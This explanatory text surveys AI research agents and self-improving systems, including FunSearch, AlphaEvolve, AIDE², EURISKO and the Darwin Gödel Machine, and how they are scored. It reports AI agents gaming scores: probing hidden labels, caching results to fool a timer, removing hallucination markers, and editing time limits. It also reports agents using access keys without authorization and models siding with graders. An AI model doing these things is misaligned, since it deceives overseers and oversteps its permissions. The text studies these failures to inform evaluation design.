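In CoinRun, a little variety in training was enough to prevent most of the failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at going to it, and more randomization helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and then spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere in a level, even where none had appeared in training. In the maze, however, agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

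Agents may not even need rewards in the new levels. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on the game of the same name with the coin always on the right, then let it continue learning without any reward information in levels where the coin and the end of the level were in different places. The paper reports that this agent generalized to pursuing the coin. The agent still needed access to those changed levels.

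The CoinRun researchers knew which two features to separate because they had deliberately made them coincide. In ordinary training, people have to guess which features of a task coincide with the reward, and some pairs are hard to separate. For example, a language model can earn the same reward by doing a job well or by learning to please its grader, and the two differ only where the grader makes a mistake.

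## The scoring program: AI agents that run machine learning research

An agent that writes code can change almost anything about a training run, including how the score is calculated if it can edit that code. Developers usually prevent this by separating the code the agent may rewrite from a scoring program, written by people, that runs whatever the agent produces and returns a number. This program plays the role that validation error played in AutoML, but the search space now includes nearly any program a language model can write, so the boundary of the editable code matters a lot.

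### FunSearch

Some of the clearest examples come from mathematics, where many answers are hard to find but easy to check. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three on a line, where lines can wrap around the edge of the grid. In two dimensions, the largest cap set contains four of the nine points, but nobody knows how many of the 6,561 points in eight dimensions a cap set can contain.

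Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used a system called FunSearch to search for large cap sets.

1. People write a scoring function and a skeleton program. The skeleton builds a set by repeatedly adding the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. The score is the size of the set. People leave open only the function that gives each point its priority.
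2. FunSearch takes two earlier versions of that function from a database, favoring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model, whose weights never change, writes a new version.
4. The scoring program runs the new version. If it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid output, FunSearch discards it. Otherwise it goes into the database with its score.

The database keeps several separate populations of programs so that the programs don't all become alike. From time to time, FunSearch deletes the weaker half of the populations and restarts each with a copy of a good program from a surviving population. After about a million samples from the language model, the search had found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before.

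The skeleton checks every point before adding it, so even a bad priority function produces a true cap set, though a small one. The size of the set is also exactly what mathematicians wanted to increase. The criterion was therefore constant, protected, human-set and valid. These four properties are much harder to achieve together when the score is a trained network's error on a sample of data.

### AlphaEvolve

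*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) extends the method from a single function of 10 or 20 lines to whole files with hundreds of lines. The user supplies a working program, an evaluation function, and comments that mark which blocks of code the system may change. In each round, the system draws a parent program and a few others from its database and shows them to Google's Gemini models along with their scores. The models propose edits, and the system applies them to the parent, runs the evaluation function on the new program and stores it.

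FunSearch needed evaluations that took at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples instead of millions, so it can use around 100 hours of computing on each candidate, enough to train and test a machine learning model. Users can set up increasingly hard tests, and a candidate that fails one doesn't go on to the next. They can also have a language model rate qualities that are hard to compute, such as simplicity. Part of the score then comes from a trained model, as with ASI-Arch.

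Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reported several gains in Google's own operations. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources and had been in use for over a year. A faster way of dividing up large matrix multiplications sped up that operation by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the operation took roughly a twentieth of training time. AlphaEvolve made one implementation of attention, a core operation in language models, up to 32.5% faster. It also proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chips, a change that had to pass checks that the circuit still computed the same function. According to daily.dev, Google has since used the system on the circuits of its next generation of TPUs.

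Gemini is the model inside AlphaEvolve, so these gains closed a small loop in which a model helped speed up the training of its successors. But the criteria were narrow. Google's engineers already knew they wanted the same matrix product in less time, and they could measure both the product and the time.

Novikov and colleagues say that people define the "What?" and the system works out the "How?". Customers using the commercial version must also design and build the evaluator themselves, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring schemes that would guide it to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out from early results. The evaluator stayed fixed during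 each run, and people rewrote it between runs.

### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, applied a very simple version of this approach to language-model training in 2026. His project, autoresearch, has three main files. The agent edits the training script, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. A person edits a page of instructions for the agent. Neither the agent nor the person is supposed to edit the third file, which prepares the data and computes the score.

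Karpathy's *AutoResearch Explorer* describes a loop in which an agent reads the files, makes one change to the training script and trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU. The agent keeps the change if validation loss, measured in bits per byte, has fallen, and discards it otherwise. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

The five-minute limit allows very different changes to be compared. A larger model is an improvement only if it learns more in the same time, and a change that only makes each training step faster can also be an improvement. But as with any short horizon, a change that helps in the first five minutes may do harm over five days. The limit also favors changes that suit the particular GPU used.

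A rule that keeps every improvement, however small, will also keep some lucky results. Suppose that none of the night's 100 changes makes any difference and that scores vary only by chance. The first change then has a one in two chance of beating the starting script, the second has a one in three chance of beating both earlier runs, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is

$$
\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{101} \approx 4.2
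$$

A log could therefore list four improvements when none are real. This hardly matters if the gains are much larger than the variation between runs, and rerunning each winner with new random seeds would show whether they are.

### AIDE²: an agent that rewrites research agents

Autoresearch improves a training script but leaves the agent that does the research unchanged. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, made the agent itself the target. Earlier agents that rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, mostly selected rewrites by their performance on ordinary programming tasks. AIDE², from the company Weco AI, selects them by their performance on AI research and development.

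AIDE² changes only the harness, the code around the language model that controls what the agent tries next, what it remembers and how it checks its work. The inner agents all use the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. An outer agent, which uses Claude Opus 4.7, proposes the changes to the harness. Weco's engineers spent two years developing this outer agent, a research agent that also serves as the human-made baseline.

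To grade a version of the inner agent, AIDE² runs it on a fixed set of tasks from three areas: training machine learning models, writing heuristics for contest-style puzzles, and improving the harnesses of other agents. Each task comes with working code and a metric. The agent edits the code, sees a public score after each attempt, and continues until it has spent a fixed number of dollars on language-model calls and computing. It then hands in one solution of its choice. A scoring program evaluates this solution on private data that the agent has never seen, and the agent's grade is the average over all T tasks:

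$$
\text{grade}(a) = \frac{r(\hat{x}_1) + r(\hat{x}_2) + \cdots + r(\hat{x}_T)}{T}
$$

Here a is the agent, x̂ₜ is the solution it handed in for task t, and r is the private score. AIDE² runs each task several times and averages the results. The outer agent studies the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far. If the rewrite gets a higher grade, it becomes the starting point for the next rewrite.

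Two parts of this design keep the grade informative. The inner agent can't tune its solutions to the private data because it sees only public scores, and no version can earn a better grade by using more resources because every version has the same budget. The outer agent can rewrite how the inner agent chooses among its own solutions, but the rule for choosing among agents stays the same.

The private scores made a difference. In three runs of the system, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a private score had beaten the current best version on the public score. A system that selected on public scores could have kept those rewrites. But the private score is hidden only from the inner agent. The outer agent sees it after every attempt, so the outer loop can overfit to it, as it could to a validation score.

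### Seven accepted rewrites

The main run lasted eight days. The outer agent made 99 proposals, and AIDE² accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-engineered agent's 0.749. AIDE² accepted two rewrites in one further run and four in another.

If rewrites had no effect, chance would produce about four acceptances in 99 graded proposals, by the same calculation as for autoresearch. Most of those would come early, while the record is still easy to beat. From step 28 onward, chance would produce about one acceptance, but the main run had five. This suggests that the outer agent was making real progress in that run, but luck could explain the counts from the other two runs.

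The better evidence comes from four benchmarks not used in the selection. The table gives average scores, and higher is better on all four.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
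| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly beat the starting agent on all of them. Its lead over the human-engineered agent is large on ALE-Bench, but about the size of the measurement error or smaller on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. The weather result is the most surprising, because no selection task involved weather or physics. It comes from one task with three runs, but the final agent reached nearly the same solution in every run, while the starting agent and the human-engineered one did so at most once.

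Some of the improvement came from shorter prompts, which allow more attempts under a fixed budget. The starting agent put its whole history into every prompt, and some of its runs ended when the prompt no longer fit into the model's memory. The final agent uses a short summary instead, and by the end of a run its prompts were about 50 times smaller on two of the benchmarks. The final agent also alternates among five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", instead of always refining its best solution. It regularly tries a different strategy on the best solution so far.

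One accepted change was a rule to avoid picking a solution that had scored high by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs, they found that the rule had never changed which solution the agent picked. They describe the discovered agents as complex and hard to interpret, and they could not tell which components produced the gains. Agents were selected by their overall grade, so a useless part could survive alongside a useful one.

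### Reward hacking and the broken scoring script

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on a type of task outside the selection set. The agents had to speed up small GPU programs called kernels, and the score they saw was each kernel's speed when it ran alone. The researchers then put the kernels into the training code of three neural networks. A kernel counted as reward hacking if it looked more than 2% faster alone but crashed or lost over half of its speed-up in real training.

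By this measure, the starting agent hacked in 55% of 38 cases, a version from the middle of the run in 39%, and the final agent in 32%. The human-engineered agent's rate was also 39%. The grade did not directly reward the drop in hacking. One possible cause is an instruction the outer agent added to the prompts, which tells the model that unseen data will decide its score and that it should prefer robust solutions.

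These percentages come from few cases. The final agent's lead over the human-engineered one is about three kernels, which could be due to chance, although the drop from the starting agent is harder to explain that way. The measure also can't distinguish a kernel that exploits the test from a legitimate one that works badly inside a larger program.

One accepted change addressed a faulty scoring script for a task in the selection set. If a solution failed any test case, the script crashed and the solution lost credit for all of them. The final agent's code contains a small patch that prevents this, and Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it.

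The repair made the criterion more valid, but it also showed that the outer agent's code could affect how the scoring script ran, so the criterion was not fully protected. An agent with the patch could earn partial credit where earlier agents got none, so its grade on that task was not strictly comparable with theirs. A human engineer who found the bug would probably have fixed the script for every agent and regraded the earlier ones.

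### Does a better agent make better agents?

If improved agents are also better at improving agents, progress could speed up with each round. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting the version from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and comparing it with the human-engineered agent in the same role. Each had three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same inner agent.

The discovered agent's runs ended with an average grade of 0.780, and the human-engineered agent's with 0.782. The discovered agent reached its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs per agent were too few to show whether this advantage was real. The researchers call the test inconclusive, and more runs would have been too expensive. AIDE² found better research agents, but it has not yet shown the acceleration that many people associate with recursive self-improvement. It improved the agents by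 changing the harness, while the models inside stayed the same.

### A fixed test for successive models

A scoring program can also stay the same while the AI systems change, so that the systems can be compared. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company repeats the same test with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. People set the goal and the checks beforehand, and Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code.

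In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The factor of 52 depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative because every model started from the same code and faced the same checks. It shows very fast progress at a task that someone else had already defined.

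### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Anthropic's researchers then gave agents a more open problem. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them with feedback that is sometimes wrong. Researchers study this by letting a small language model play the person. The small model labels examples, with many mistakes, and the task is to train a larger model on those labels so that it does nearly as well as if the labels had been correct. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

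$$
\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}
$$

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. A PGR of 0.23 means the student reaches 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4%.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two people spend seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of preferences between chat replies. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum, and their best PGR was 0.97.

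The agents had far more working hours than the two researchers they were compared with. People chose the problem, the models, the data and the score, and gave each agent a different research direction. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few methods and made slower progress. But prescribing a fixed sequence of research steps produced worse results than letting the agents organize their own work.

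The researchers kept the correct labels out of the agents' reach. An agent sent its predictions to a remote server and got back only a score. This protected the scoring program from edits, but the scores still revealed information about the labels. An agent could change its answer to one test example and submit again. If the score went up, the new answer was correct. Some agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of. Others trained models with many random seeds, picked the model with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation.

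None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours of research. With unlimited submissions, the test set had in effect become a validation set, so the 0.97 probably overestimates performance on untouched data. The ideas still had some value. When the researchers applied the best one to mathematics and coding problems, it worked on both, while another worked only on mathematics.

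One of the top ideas worked less well when applied to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, raising the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues tried only one way of drawing out what the larger model knew, and they suspect it was not the right one. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to find them. They think the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without overfitting.

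A later study did better in this respect. Anthropic had Claude look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and flattery, and tested the results on benchmarks that Claude had not seen during the search. The best methods still worked on those benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 also spent 60 hours working on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version.

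Anthropic added more protection this time. One agent read every proposed method before Claude could run it, and a second check of about 1,600 transcripts found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of them. The benchmarks are still only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

### How far these agents are researchers

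A researcher also has to decide which experiment to do next. Anthropic looked for signs of this ability in models, using its employees' sessions with Claude. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and taken a detour, and asked several models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion in 51% of cases in November 2025 and in 64% in April 2026. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

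In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents produce with a scoring program and plenty of time. They had seven models attempt 36 tasks three times each, such as improving a model or speeding up GPU code. Each task had a working but deliberately poor starting point, a time limit of 2 to 12 hours, and a program that scored the final result from 0 to 1. The best and worst models differed by 0.237 in average score, but by only 0.122 when only each model's best attempt at each task counted. With a reliable scoring program, people can therefore make up for part of a weaker model's inconsistency by running the model several times and keeping the best result.

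Li and colleagues then looked at each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all. The largest group, 44%, combined several established techniques. Only three solutions contained an idea that clearly went beyond known approaches. One of these predicted the next video frame by estimating how the picture moves. The researchers conclude that today's agents are closer to engineering optimizers than to fully autonomous researchers.

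The count of three is probably low. A language model sorted the solutions first, and people checked only those it had labeled novel, so they could remove mistaken labels but not find ideas it had missed. The tasks also rewarded performance rather than originality, and a human engineer with the same instructions might well have combined known techniques too. The conclusion still fits the other evidence, in which the agents did best where people had already expressed a research question as a numerical score.

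Sixteen of the 252 solutions exploited a shortcut in the evaluation, more than five times the number that contained a new idea. Agents could also carry such shortcuts from one task to another. In a separate experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote down lessons from one task and used them on the next, where it had to speed up the calculation of a digital fingerprint for data. It computed the fingerprint during the warm-up, stored it, and returned the stored answer once the timer started. Its best score rose by 0.62, although the calculation was no faster.

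## When the optimizer can change or exploit its own score

Gemini used a stored fingerprint to raise its speed score without changing the benchmark's timer. With write access to the timer's code, an agent could have changed the recorded time directly. A program can also look fast because the machine was idle during the test. In all three cases the score rises although the program is no faster, but each has a different cause and requires a different check.

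A search overfits by chance when it keeps a design because random variation inflated its score, as with the top scorer among 100 equally good networks. It exploits a flaw when it earns a high score in a way the criterion fails to rule out, while the evaluator works exactly as programmed. It alters the evaluator when it changes the program that computes the score, or the data and records that program depends on.

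| Failure | In the tumor search | A check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting by chance | The winning network happens to suit the 1,000 validation scans | Score it on fresh scans from the same clinics |
| Exploiting a flaw | One clinic supplied most of the tumors, and the network recognizes that clinic's scanner | Score it on scans in which tumors are equally common at every clinic |
| Altering the evaluator or its records | An agent edits the scoring script or the file of results | Run the original script on a machine the agent can't reach |

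An exploit shows that the criterion is not valid for the designs the search has reached, while an alteration shows that the criterion was not protected. Reward hacking includes both, but not high scores that are due to luck.

### EURISKO

One of the earliest clear examples of an optimizer changing its own score comes from EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began planning in 1976. It searched for new concepts in fields such as mathematics and circuit design, and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. As Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983), the program stored each heuristic as a record with named entries for its conditions, actions, creator and Worth, a rating from 0 to 1,000 of how useful it had been. Because heuristics were records like any others, one heuristic could edit another.

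One of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced, H59, quickly reached almost the highest possible Worth. Lenat's group could not see why until they monitored it closely and found that whenever a new conjecture with high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rule for assigning credit worked correctly, but H59 had given it false records. EURISKO generated many new rules and its scoring favored one that had this effect, so no intention to deceive was required.

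Lenat found the problem hard to fix because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He finally put a small amount of code on a protected "meta-level" that the rest of the system could not modify, and he did not have to change the formula for Worth.

The heuristics EURISKO generated could also affect which heuristics it deleted. In another experiment, it produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. EURISKO happened to pick this heuristic as one of the first to delete, which ended the problem.

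EURISKO is better known for winning a national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981 and again in 1982. Players designed fleets of spaceships under more than 100 pages of rules, and EURISKO found odd gaps in those rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101. The first hit left 100 people, which was still enough to run the ship.

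Lenat describes these discoveries as loopholes with little application to real naval design. He did not mind, because his goal was to win the tournament. If a navy had used the game to choose its ships, the same designs would have been exploits. Whether a high score counts as an exploit therefore depends on what people wanted from it, which can't be determined from the scoring code alone.

### Requiring a proof

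The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a theoretical design with a much stricter rule for accepting changes. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) summarizes it, the machine rewrites its own code only once it has proved that the rewrite increases expected utility. In simplified form, it needs a proof that

$$
\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{rewrite}] > \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{no rewrite}]
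$$

where u is the machine's current utility function, its measure of success. Even a rewrite that replaces u has to count as an improvement by the u in force at the time.

A proof of this kind removes the problem of lucky scores, because the machine never relies on a noisy sample of results, but it does not remove exploits. Suppose EURISKO had followed the same rule. If u counted real discoveries, H59's trick of adding a false entry to the list of discoverers would not raise u, so the machine could not prove that the trick was a gain. But the machine could correctly prove that the trick raises u if u were the recorded Worth. People would still have to write a u that measures what they want.

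Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will help. For instance, a tool for running tests may improve one coding agent and confuse another, depending on each agent's model and tasks. They kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself, but tested its changes on benchmarks instead of requiring proof that they would help.

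### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The language model's weights never change.

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favors agents with high scores and agents that have few descendants so far.
2. The parent analyzes the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes one new feature.
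3. The parent adds this feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on coding tasks. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent.

The archive lets the search return to an agent that looked unpromising at first. In the run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems in Python, the score dropped twice along the line of agents that led to the final winner.

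Over 80 rounds on SWE-bench, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run of 80 rounds on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the best score went from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the program had added finer editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best. In a control run, the starting agent, rather than the improved agents, made every modification, and the gains soon tapered off.

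Most of the improvement was real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, although the search had never used that benchmark. With a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent using the same model.

Some of the winning agent's score during the search on Polyglot was probably luck. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on at most 50 tasks, and the winner solved 38.0% of them. On the full benchmark it solved 30.7%, while the starting agent's score hardly changed. A seven-point drop is about what chance produces on 50 tasks.

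The system could rewrite the agent but not the code that maintains the archive and picks the parents. Zhang and colleagues kept this code fixed to save compute, and they suggest letting agents modify it in future work.

### A perfect score from missing markers

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same system to reduce a kind of hallucination. The language model sometimes wrote a tool command and an invented result as ordinary text when its prompt became very long. For example, it might write that all tests had passed when it had never run them.

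To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers into the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers showed up in the model's text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each task, an agent received up to 1 point for avoiding hallucination and, if it succeeded, up to 1 more for actually using tools. The final score was the average over three tasks.

After 150 rounds, the second-best agent scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried several solutions, such as deleting invented tool results from the output. The best agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still hallucinated. Although the instructions said not to change the markers that the detector relied on, the agent's code no longer wrote them, so the detector missed the hallucinations.

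This case is hard to classify as either an exploit or an alteration. The scoring functions stayed as the researchers had written them, and the agent was free to edit its own code, including the logging. Seen this way, it exploited a flaw in the score, which counted missing markers as good behavior. But the evaluator relied on those markers as records, so removing them was much like H59's false entry in the list of discoverers. Calling it an alteration is more useful in practice because it points to the repair Lenat chose, which here would mean writing the log with code that the agent can't edit.

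Zhang and colleagues found the problem by examining the agent, and traced it to a particular edit using the archive's record of every change. They had already hidden the scoring functions from the agents, because agents gamed the score this way more often when they could read the functions. Hiding them reduced the gaming but did not eliminate it. A program that returned only the top scorer would have delivered an agent that still hallucinated and passed over one that had partly solved the problem.

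### Time limits, kernels and borrowed models

Systems that do machine learning research have done similar things. In 2024 the company Sakana AI and its academic partners presented The AI Scientist, which proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. When some of its experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The developers recommended running such systems in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions. A time limit is part of the budget and therefore part of the evaluation criterion, so the edit was an attempt to alter the criterion even though no scoring script was involved.

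In February 2025 Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes GPU kernels, and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for common operations. Programmers outside the company reran some of the kernels and found that one with a large reported speed-up was slower than the standard version. Sakana then acknowledged that a memory flaw in its evaluation code had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The kernels exploited the evaluator without rewriting it. Sakana tightened the evaluation and revised its claims.

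*PostTrainBench* (2026) gives agents a broader job. Each agent gets a small language model that has had only its initial training, one GPU and ten hours, and has to raise the model's score on a particular benchmark, such as a set of competition mathematics problems. The best agent reached 23.2% on average, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers had trained to follow instructions. The benchmark's researchers also found three kinds of rule-breaking, which damage the result in different ways:

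- Some agents trained the model on the test questions. The score then no longer shows how the model would do on new questions, and a fresh test set would reveal the problem.
- Some downloaded a model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions and handed that in. The score is accurate for this model, and a fresh test set would confirm it. It is misleading only as a measure of the agent's ability to train one.
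- Some found access keys for paid AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. The model may really have improved, so the score may be correct in every respect. The agent still did something that nobody had authorized.

### Are these ordinary bugs?

Skeptics can reply that scoring programs have bugs like all other programs, and that people find the bugs and improve the next version. Protected code dealt with H59, and a tighter evaluation dealt with the faulty kernels. AIDE²'s rate of reward hacking even fell while the system was optimizing for something else.

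The reply is right for many of these cases, and some evidence suggests that careful design helps. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, compares PostTrainBench with Karpathy's autoresearch. Reports of cheating are much rarer for autoresearch, although many more people use it. Autoresearch agents start with a set of supporting files, whereas PostTrainBench agents start with a nearly empty workspace. The comparison uses counts of reports rather than rates of cheating, and hobbyists may check their results less thoroughly than benchmark designers do. But an agent with a narrower job probably has fewer ways to go wrong.

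Someone has to notice the bug first, which is hard when it produces the high score people were hoping for. Lenat's group looked into H59 because it seemed so good. Zhang and colleagues examined an agent with a perfect score. Sakana published its speed-ups before anyone had caught the mistake, and outsiders could find it only because the company had released the kernels. In all three cases, people discovered the failure by looking at how the system got its score.

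Fixing one flaw can also leave or create others. After EURISKO won in 1981, the tournament's organizers changed the rules and removed most of the features its fleet had relied on. The new rules allowed new combinations, and EURISKO won again the next year with mostly fast, unarmored ships, whereas its main ship in 1981 had been slow and heavily armored. PostTrainBench's rules may have a similar history. According to *BAITBENCH*, several are so specific that they look like patches for cheating in early experiments.

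Better scoring would not have stopped the agent from using the access keys. The remedy is to keep the keys out of its reach and check how it obtained its data. The reply also does not easily account for a failure that can leave every score correct.

### Models that side with the grader

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, a grader scores its answers. The grader is usually automatic, such as a set of tests or another model. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, a model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward.

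Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The researchers call the model a reward-seeker if its copies behave very differently depending on the grader's supposed preference.

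They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% figure is close to how often the late version broke its promise before reading any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. They show that its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted.

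Højmark and colleagues tested whether later versions are simply more easily influenced by documents. They used harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. As training went on, the models sided more and more with the grader against users or developers. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader. This makes it less plausible that a general susceptibility to documents explains the trend, although the trend's strength varied among the tasks.

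Reward hacking seems to strengthen the tendency. The grader's supposed preferences shifted behavior by an average of 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, and by 86 points in a version trained to reward-hack.

It is unclear how general these results are. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this does not refute the finding about o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

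### Why varied training may not help

Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training, which worked in CoinRun, would also fix reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well in every new environment too, so training won't penalize the reward-seeking.

Other researchers have tried to work out mathematically when such a trait spreads. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 for answers that show a trait and 0 for all others, and let T be the share of answers that show it. If ω is the factor by which one training step changes the probability of an answer, then

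$$
T_{t+1} - T_t = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega_t, s)
$$

Suppose 20% of a model's answers come from reasoning about the grader, and a training step makes these answers 10% more likely. Their share rises to 22%, and the covariance is 0.02. This can happen even if the reward doesn't target the trait, as long as answers with the trait happen to earn more. In the paper's simulations, two runs can have identical reward curves while the trait changes differently, so developers who watch only the reward would miss the difference.

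*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) develops a more detailed framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If all 1,000 steps of a training run take place in one environment, a habit that works only there can be reinforced in every step. If the steps are spread evenly over 100 environments, each such habit can be reinforced in only about ten, while reasoning about the grader can still earn reward in all 1,000.

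*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model, though only as a hypothesis. The model compares reward-seeking with habits that earn reward without any thought about reward. In the model, even if reasoning about reward is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant by the end.

Reward-seeking and doing what the developers intend both work in many environments, so training on a variety of environments does not by itself favor either one. Reward-seeking earns more where the grader makes a mistake, and correcting the grader removes that advantage. But once both strategies earn the same reward everywhere, training no longer pushes a model that already seeks reward to change, and developers cannot detect the problem from its scores.

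## Learned evaluators and evaluators that evolve

The evaluator that scores a model during training is often another trained model, because no simple program can check whether an essay is good or a research plan makes sense. Developers can retrain such an evaluator, replace it, or let it evolve along with the systems it scores. They then need an anchor, which is a fixed set of correct answers or human judgments to test the evaluator against. For example, a hospital could let a model grade its tumor reports and test that model every month on 200 reports that its doctors have graded.

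### From human preferences to self-assessment

A reward model learns to predict human choices. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training adjusts the model's scores r to fit these choices:

$$
P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}
$$

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. The reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody has read, and reinforcement learning trains a language model to produce answers that score higher. Human comparisons that developers kept out of the reward model's training can serve as a fixed check on its scores.

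Developers can also have a language model make most of the comparisons. They write down principles, such as honesty and avoiding harm, and the model picks the answer that follows them better. People still set the principles, but the model decides what they mean in each case.

A general-purpose language model can act as a judge when given only a prompt. Chen and colleagues cite research in which such judges agreed with people about 80% of the time. The judges also had biases, including favoring longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own writing.

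In a self-rewarding model, the same network writes the answers, scores them and trains on the results, so its errors in writing and scoring are likely to coincide. According to another study in the survey, if the reward depends on the model's confidence, training reinforces its most confident errors.

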